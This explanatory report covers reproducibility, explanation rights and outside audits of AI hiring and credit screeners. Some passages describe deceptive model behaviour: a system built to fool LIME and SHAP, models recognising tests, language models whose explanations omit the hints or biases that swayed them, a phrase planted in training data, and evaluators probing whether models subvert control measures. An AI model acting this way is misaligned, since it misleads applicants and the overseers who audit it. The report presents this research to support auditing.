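### How often outputs change

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both are correct, but each token influences the ones that follow, so a small difference can grow. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to 350 requests run one at a time with answers to the same requests run on a busy server. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference.

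These differences can affect test scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tried 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one 16-bit format, a model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit calculations, the standard deviation was zero on the contest and 0.12 points on the larger set.

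Tests of verdicts are closer to what a screener does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* examined two models that judge other models' answers.

| Model | Changed verdicts at temperature 1 | Changed verdicts at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Both models are old now, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) covers only 29 questions. In November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer "decision models", which give probabilities for a set of possible answers in one step instead of writing text. When Subramanian repeated 50 requests to five hosted services, they gave the same verdict 96% to 100% of the time. By the 3/n rule, even 50 matches out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of change of up to 6%.

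### An applicant at the cutoff

Rounding rarely affects clear cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. An applicant at 0.98 is therefore safe, but one near a cutoff of 0.62 may not be.

Suppose the screener stores its scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The format has only 128 values from 0.5 up to 1, about 0.004 apart, and the two nearest the cutoff are 0.617 and 0.621. If a different order of addition raises our applicant's score from 0.617 to 0.621, her application goes to a recruiter instead of being rejected. If 800 applicants a year receive one of those two scores, and one in twenty would receive the other on a rerun, the outcome for 40 people a year depends on the server's workload.

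The employer could correctly reply that these applicants are practically tied and that its recruiters disagree with each other far more often, which is a good reason not to reject people automatically for missing the cutoff by 0.003. The employer could instead send everyone between 0.60 and 0.64 to a recruiter. Rounding would still put some people just below 0.60, but they would be well short of the original cutoff.

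Rounding also gives a dishonest vendor an excuse when a rerun doesn't match the log, and an investigator may be unable to prove that someone altered the record or supplied the wrong model. The vendor should measure the normal variation in advance, for example by rerunning 1,000 stored applications every month. If the screener's scores normally move by at most 0.004, rounding can't plausibly explain a difference of 0.05. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) uses a similar idea for financial work, allowing some figures to differ by 5% but requiring references to sources to match exactly.

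### What repeatable outputs cost

Engineers can make a server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. In tests with 50 trials each, the ordinary server produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode always produced one. It also works at higher temperatures, because users can set the seed, a number that determines the random draws.

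The slowdown can be much greater on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that one request for a repeatable answer slowed all 11 requests in its batch, cutting the server's total output by 56%. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then checks it in blocks of a fixed size and redoes any part that differs, so it mostly slows the requests that need a repeatable answer. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead fill up each batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant. In their test, one step took 19 milliseconds normally, 88 with fixed-order calculations and 33 with their method, which guarantees the same output only on the same hardware and software, in the same number format. Du and colleagues' partial remedy for differences between formats adds less than 4% to the running time, but it stops helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

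This overhead matters for a company serving millions of users, but hardly for the screener. If each application takes two seconds, a year's worth takes about 56 hours. A vendor with its own computer could avoid batching by processing applications one at a time, but a vendor that rents a shared model depends on what the host offers.

It can also make less of the decision depend on the model giving the same output each time. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a process can be deterministic even if not every run of the model is. If the model only extracts facts from the CV and ordinary code applies the job's requirements, anyone can repeat the second step exactly from the stored facts, although extracting the facts again might give a different result.

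*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) goes further and says that if repeated runs ever give different decisions, nobody can validate the audit logs afterwards. This is too strong, because a protected log can still show what the system did. But an investigator who can't reproduce the output has to rely on that log alone.

### Agents and records held by several companies

An agent is a system in which a model chooses its own next steps, such as searching a database or sending an email. *Agentic Security* describes a security-testing agent whose customers got different numbers of findings from the same scan of unchanged code. If an agent makes L random choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, two runs match completely with a probability of at most

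κᴸ

If a rerun has a 99% chance of repeating each choice (κ = 0.99), its chance of repeating every choice is 37% for 100 choices and under 1% for 500. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore recommends leaving fewer choices to the model where possible, which helps more than lowering the temperature. Two runs that make different choices can still reach the same conclusion.

An investigator can replay an agent's work using the stored replies from its tools instead of querying the live databases, which may have changed. This works until the agent makes a different choice and sends a request that has no stored reply. The replay must also be cut off from external systems, or the agent might send rejection emails again. During normal use, the agent should log each action before and after taking it, so that a crash in between leaves a trace.

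The hardest cases involve several companies. Suppose the employer's hiring agent sends our applicant's CV to the vendor's screener, looks up her crane licence in a register run by another firm, and rejects her. The evidence is then in four places:

| Company | What its records show | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The agent's steps and messages | How the screener reached its score |
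| Vendor | The text it received, the model version and the score | Whether the agent left out part of the CV |
| Maker of the underlying model | Which version and machine answered | What the answer was for |
| Licence register | The search and its result | That a job depended on it |

The draft ISO standard states that logs can come from several interacting AI systems and requires providers to document interfaces with other systems. But the AI Act's retention duties cover only the logs that each provider or deployer controls. The register may be neither, so it may have no duty under the Act to keep anything. The employer has to settle in its contracts what records each company keeps, for how long, and who may see them after a complaint.

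The companies can make their records easier to combine by attaching the same case number to every message and synchronising their clocks. Each could also include the original request in every reply and add a digital signature, which is a code that others can check but can't forge. If the register's signed reply shows that it found no licence for "Mary Byrne", but the name on the CV is "Marie Byrne", the investigator knows that the error happened before the request reached the register. Only the register's own records, not its signature, could show whether it searched its files properly.

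## Explaining a decision to the person affected

Logs and archived models help an investigator, but our applicant has only a rejection email. What more she can demand depends on where she lives, what kind of decision it was, and whether a person took part in it.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years about whether this includes an explanation of her own case.

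The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal.

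The Court set out what a company in this position owes:

- It must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used.
- A formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity is no excuse.
- For a profile like CK's, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
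- If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she sees. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The ruling gives CK no way to check the explanation herself. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so she could test whether the company's account was true. The Court did not require this, so people in her position still depend on a regulator or judge to catch a false explanation.

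An earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, prevents companies from avoiding these duties by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. A score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A screening vendor therefore can't assume it is exempt because it only supplies the score.

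Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the decision, so it would help a candidate whom a recruiter rejected after glancing at her score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Our applicant was rejected without human involvement, so she would mainly rely on the GDPR.

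It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. An employer could argue that the rules defining a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, so no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

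A separate rule for credit has applied since 20 November 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a borrower can get a clear explanation, express her view and have the decision reviewed whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this right displaces Article 86 for credit scoring.

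### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors they actually scored. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is sufficient, even if she can't tell whether hers was too short.

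Under the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender could not use a complex algorithm, such as a learned model, if this left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and remains in force. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices that give these reasons. A lender that can't tell why its model refused someone is therefore still taking a legal risk, though the CFPB is less likely to pursue the lender.

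The United States has no general right to an explanation for other automated decisions. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. The state has also adopted rules on when a company may decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

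### Three ways to produce an explanation

Suppose a simplified screener scores an applicant on whether she has a crane licence (A) and whether she has had a recent warehouse job (B). A alone adds 10 points, B alone adds 20, and both together add 50. Applicants need 45 points. The file converter dropped our applicant's last job, so the screener counts only her licence and gives her 10.

**An interpretable model** is simple enough for people to follow its calculation. Here the employer could publish the whole rule: 10 points for a licence, 20 for a recent job, and 20 more for having both. This explanation can't misdescribe the calculation, because it is the calculation. But a person or a program still has to get the facts from the CV, and the error in this case happened at that step.

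**Feature attribution** divides a score among the inputs. Engineers use it for models that are too complicated to read, and the most common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average contribution. For an applicant who has both:

- If A comes first, it adds 10, and B then adds 40.
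- If B comes first, it adds 20, and A then adds 30.

The method credits A with (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and B with (40 + 20)/2 = 30. These add up to 50 because the method splits the 20-point bonus equally. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so for most models the software estimates the credits from a sample of them.

These credits also depend on a baseline, which is the applicant that the method uses for comparison. The example compared someone who had both with someone who had neither. If the comparison is with someone who already has a licence, A gets 0 and B gets 40. For our rejected applicant, who seems to have only a licence, the choice matters even more:

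| Compared with someone who has | Their score | Credit for her licence | Credit for her missing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| A recent job only | 20 | +20 | −30 |
| Both | 50 | 0 | −40 |

Each row is calculated correctly from the same model and the same CV. The first gives her no reason for the rejection, while the last identifies the missing job. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless it states its baseline, and a company could choose the baseline that makes its decision look best.

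American credit rules leave lenders a similar choice. Under the CFPB commentary, they can select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average for people who barely passed or the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 5 for length of residence. If people who barely passed average 45 and 12, her worst factor is income. If all applicants average 38 and 18, it is length of residence. A notice could list both, but with 20 factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of average can determine which ones she learns about.

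**A counterfactual** describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "with a recent warehouse job, you would have passed". The Court suggested this might be enough for CK. It is easy to understand, and the employer can check it by changing the CV and running the model again. Our applicant would notice the mistake at once, because she did list a recent job.

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, though, and some are useless as advice. In Górski's example, a borrower learns that the bank would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. She can't act on that, but she could use it in court. An employer could prefer counterfactuals that hide such factors, telling a 58-year-old applicant to get another licence when being 50 would also have been enough. The employer should therefore search for changes to sensitive factors too, even when it is looking for advice to give the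 applicant.

Górski objects more broadly that technical explanations can formally satisfy the law while helping nobody, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He wants companies to justify decisions by legal and social standards as well. An attribution might show that a career break lowered an applicant's score by 15 points without addressing whether the employer was entitled to count it. He is persuasive about what people need to contest a decision, but a justification alone can also mislead them. An employer could give an excellent reason for requiring recent experience when the model had lowered the applicant's score for something else.

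### When attributions disagree or mislead

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, because they rarely have anything to compare it with.

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same predictions, using data that included loan applicants and criminal defendants. The methods often disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or whether they counted for or against the person. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their own work, and they had no established way to resolve them. The methods measure slightly different things, so a disagreement doesn't prove that any of them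 contains an error. But a lender that must give the "principal reasons" for a decision can't treat the list its software produces as the only correct one.

A dishonest company can also build a model that fools the tools used to explain its decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two popular tools: LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both send the model many altered copies of a person's data, often with combinations of values that no real person would have. The researchers trained a detector to spot these copies, then built a system that judged real defendants purely by race but used a harmless feature for the copies. LIME generally named the harmless feature as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool, but its results also became misleading.

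This resembles the earlier problem of models that recognise tests, except that someone builds in the deception on purpose. An auditor who can only query the system through the vendor's website may miss it. Access to the code and weights makes the deception easier to find, and realistic test cases are harder for the software to recognise as tests.

### Language models that leave out what influenced them

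A language model can write its own explanation, which reads much better than a list of credits. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text could be sent to the applicant, but it isn't guaranteed to mention what decided her case.

To test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as that an expert prefers answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and an accurate explanation should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint.

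| Measure | Hint acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Least faithful model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Most faithful model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints about consistency, across all models | 35.5% |
| Hints that appealed to the wish to please, across all models | 53.9% |

The model family and training method predicted faithfulness better than size did, so a vendor can't assume that a larger model's explanations will be more faithful. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on how one judges whether a passage acknowledges the hint. Young reports that three methods of judging the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

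A model's final answer can also omit an influence that its preliminary reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its preliminary reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The study counted keywords, and a model may repeat a hint without stating that it relied on it, so these figures probably overstate how often the preliminary reasoning disclosed the hint's influence. Even so, an investigator should ask for that reasoning as well as the final answer.

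*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks less artificial than exam questions with hints, and much closer to the screener's: 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model first suggested factors that might affect the decisions. The study then compared decisions on two versions of each application that differed only in one factor. It flagged a factor if it changed decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

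In one of the loan tests, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In an example from the paper, the model treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but decided that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other. Either explanation would sound reasonable to an applicant who saw only that one.

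In hiring, the unmentioned effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. Several models favoured women and applicants with names common among Black Americans, and one favoured Spanish speakers. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, so some of these effects might be fair, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in some jobs. Only 67% of the detected effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so the evidence is weaker for some factors than others. The seven models tested are no longer the newest, so a vendor needs to repeat the test on its own model.

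The method is the most useful part for the vendor because it tests what changes the decision instead of relying on the model's explanation. But it measures a factor's effect across many applications. If religion changes 4% of decisions, the employer can't tell whether it changed the decision about a particular person without also rerunning her application both ways.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

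Interpretability researchers look inside the model for the cause of a decision. A language model represents ideas as patterns of activity across many units, and researchers can train a second network to separate these patterns into "features", such as one that is active when the text mentions Texas. They then trace which features activate which others, and test the result by switching a feature off or replacing it.

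*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then in commercial use, reached some of its answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own account, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and saw the predicted effect.

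Researchers also found that a model's written explanation of its own arithmetic was wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, it produced a description of carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured just part of the computation, and a person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a CV has several hundred. A vendor might use the method to investigate a few disputed rejections, but couldn't use it to explain 80,000 a year.

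Changing something inside a model can be easier than explaining everything it does. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found patterns associated with race and gender inside several models that screened CVs. In realistic hiring tests, interview offer rates had differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralising those patterns reduced the difference, always to under 2.5% and usually to under 1%. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which vendors normally lack when they rent a model from another company.

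### A letter the employer could defend

An employer can write a useful explanation without any of these advanced methods if it has good logs and can rerun the model. For example:

> Our software rejected your application, and no recruiter read it. The software found a crane licence and six years of warehouse work on your CV, ending in 2021, and no job after that. We ran your application again with an added warehouse job from 2021 to the present, and it passed. If you have had such a job, you can reply to this email and a recruiter will read your CV.

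The employer can check every sentence in the letter against the log or the rerun, and none of them relies on the model's description of itself. The letter tells the applicant which information the system used, what would have changed the result, and how to challenge it. It doesn't tell her whether the screener also disadvantaged her for some other reason, or whether it treats people like her worse in general. If the employer finds another reason when it reruns her application, the letter would be misleading without it.

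### Should high-stakes models be interpretable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simplified account of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead. She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. Anyone can see that the rules treat young men differently, and can object to that. The rules are about as accurate as Northpointe's commercial risk score.

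This argument settles the matter only if a simple model performs about as well on the task. That is often true when the data are a table of meaningful numbers, as in lending, and a lender should have to try a simple model before claiming otherwise. It is much less plausible for camera images or free text. Her point about inaccurate explanations also applies mainly to simplified copies of a model. A counterfactual that the employer has verified by rerunning the model is exactly true of that model for that case, though it explains only part of the decision.

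The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems with examples from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium works is still uncertain, but that doctors had evidence both drugs helped. He argues that plausible theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, so requiring an explanation could harm patients if it makes a system less accurate.

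London's argument applies only if someone has measured the system's accuracy against the right outcome, on people like those it will judge. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had a tumour, but the employer can't check whether it was right to reject someone. The argument also concerns patients as a group, and even an excellent accuracy figure wouldn't have revealed the job missing from our applicant's record or given her a way to correct the error.

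*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) objects that critics ask more of machines than of people. There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A recruiter's account of why she rejected someone may be no more faithful than a language model's.

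The argument for holding human and algorithmic decisions to the same standard works only if opacity does the same damage in both cases. *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard, partly because people can usually make sense of each other's reasons in ways that don't carry over to machines. A single model can also repeat its blind spots on a large scale, which is another reason to be stricter with software.

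Laws differ on whether the right to an explanation depends on automation. In Europe, the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic does, so our applicant would not have it if a recruiter had rejected her without software. American credit law covers human and automated decisions alike. A loan officer who refuses someone must give the principal reasons, and under the CFPB commentary these must relate to factors the officer actually reviewed.

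## Having the system audited by outsiders

The employer's letter helps our applicant only if it is true. She has no way to check it, but an outside auditor could. European law lets the vendor assess its own hiring system, though an employer can demand an outside audit in the purchase contract. New York City requires one.

### Terms to settle before the first test

The vendor, the employer and the auditor should agree on six things in writing:

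1. Fix a claim that could turn out to be false. Nobody can test "the screener is fair". An auditor can test "version 4.2, used for warehouse and crane jobs in Ireland, advances women and men at rates whose ratio is at least 0.8".
2. Check that the auditor is independent. It should not have helped to build the screener, own shares in the vendor or depend on the vendor for much of its income. Its fee should be the same whatever it finds.
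3. List the access it will have, including which version, records and employees.
4. Let the auditor draw the sample from recent applications. A vendor that supplies the sample can leave out the awkward CVs.
5. Set the threshold, and a sample large enough to test it, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a ratio of 0.77 may persuade everyone that 0.75 was always good enough.
6. Decide who sees the report, what the vendor may remove from it and how long the vendor may delay it.

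Much of this is already expected in aviation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes three conditions that aerospace audits meet: the auditors are external, they follow a traceable process based on a standard, and they test a requirement at the level where it applies. To check a claim about who gets rejected, auditors would therefore need to test the whole screener, including the file converter and the cutoff. AI audits seldom go that far. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They also searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that cover more than the model. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

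### What each kind of access can miss

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send in CVs and compare the scores | Triggers nobody thinks to try, and a different model behind the auditor's login |
| Weights and internals | Run the model without limits, search for inputs that change its score, and examine its internal activity | Faults in the converter, the choice of cutoff, what recruiters do with the scores |
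| Documents and staff | Read test results and complaints, and ask engineers what worries them | Faults that nobody at the vendor has noticed or will admit |

Suppose the staffing agency from the earlier example has planted its odd phrase in the training data. An auditor who can only send queries has almost no chance of finding that phrase, even if she submits 10,000 CVs. If she also has the model's weights, she can search systematically for words that raise the score, although no known search is certain to find them all. If she has the training records, she might notice that one agency's clients do suspiciously well with one recruiter.

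The 9,000 CVs that the converter couldn't read, by contrast, left no trace in the weights, but an engineer could quickly tell her about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this kind of access when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025. It received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The company supplies this evidence, so an auditor should use queries or weights to check what the staff say.

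### A bias audit of the screener

Suppose the auditor finds that the screener advances 22% of women and 17% of men. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

17 / 22 = 0.77

Under the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. But a ratio on its own doesn't reveal how many people it is based on. The auditor also has to ask how often a gap of 5 percentage points would arise by chance if the screener treated both groups alike. With n people in each group and a combined selection rate p of 19.5%, chance typically moves the gap by about

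√[2p(1 − p)/n]

This quantity is the standard error of the gap.

| | 200 women and 200 men | 2,000 women and 2,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 44 and 34 | 440 and 340 |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.0 points | 1.25 points |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | About 21% | About 1 in 15,000 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.52 to 1.15 | 0.68 to 0.88 |

With 200 in each group, the gap could easily be chance. If a screener treated women and men alike, about a quarter of audits this small would still produce a ratio below 0.8. Audits this small would also miss real problems. If the true rates were 22% and 17%, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant gap only about a quarter of the time. The auditor would need about 1,000 in each group to find it four times out of five.

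With 2,000 people in each group, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The auditor can be confident that men do worse, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8, because the interval in the last row of the table extends to 0.88. She would need about 27,000 people in each group to settle that, if the measured rates stayed the same. The employer receives enough applications for this, provided that enough applicants state their sex.

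### What the ratio can't show

The ratio doesn't explain the gap. Suppose that crane jobs are harder to get than warehouse jobs, and that men apply for them more often:

| | Women advanced | Men advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 405 of 1,500 (27%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |
| Crane jobs | 35 of 500 (7%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| All jobs | 440 of 2,000 (22%) | 340 of 2,000 (17%) |

Within each kind of job, the ratio is exactly 1. The overall gap comes entirely from which jobs people applied for, so retraining the model to close it would mean favouring men within each job. The overall ratio can also hide discrimination, because a screener that disadvantages women for both kinds of job can still have an overall ratio of 1 if women apply mostly for the kind that is easier to get.

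Even a ratio of 1 within each job doesn't mean the screener picks the right people. It could select the best women and choose men at random, and the ratio would still be 1. To detect this, the auditor needs to know which rejected applicants deserved an interview, for example from the employer's yearly recheck of randomly chosen rejections.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The screener rejects 78% of women and 83% of men, a ratio of 0.94. That looks much more reassuring than the 0.77 ratio of selection rates, although both describe the same decisions.

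### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required this kind of audit for software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. It must also post a summary on its website and notify candidates that it uses the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply however low its ratios are, although publishing them might help someone sue for discrimination. The law also doesn't require an audit for age bias, so the required audit wouldn't test how the screener treats applicants over 60, even though its training data included few of them.

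*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law or was exempt. Our employer would clearly be covered if it used the screener for jobs in New York, since the screener rejects people automatically. But it could argue that it was exempt if a recruiter glanced at each CV and treated the score as one factor among several.

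In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law until June 2025, and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department had reviewed 32 employers' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers that nobody investigates. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one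 to ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

The city enforces the law poorly and doesn't know who uses the software. Better-trained staff and more inspections could fix the enforcement, but finding the users would require a rule that doesn't depend on each employer's view of its own tool, such as a public register of everyone who buys one.

### Auditors inside the frontier developers

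A vendor that builds a screener on a general-purpose model can't inspect how the model's maker trains and controls the model. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested such models through external interfaces. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends that outside assessors work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. In 2026, two developers of the most capable ("frontier") models began to let assessors in.

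Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, including company equipment, office space and internal tools. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customers' data and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

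METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working there full-time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

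The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. It also says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader range than the categories announced in October covered. The assessment began before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies including Anthropic, states that it leaves out no redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted.

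OpenAI followed in November with four assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

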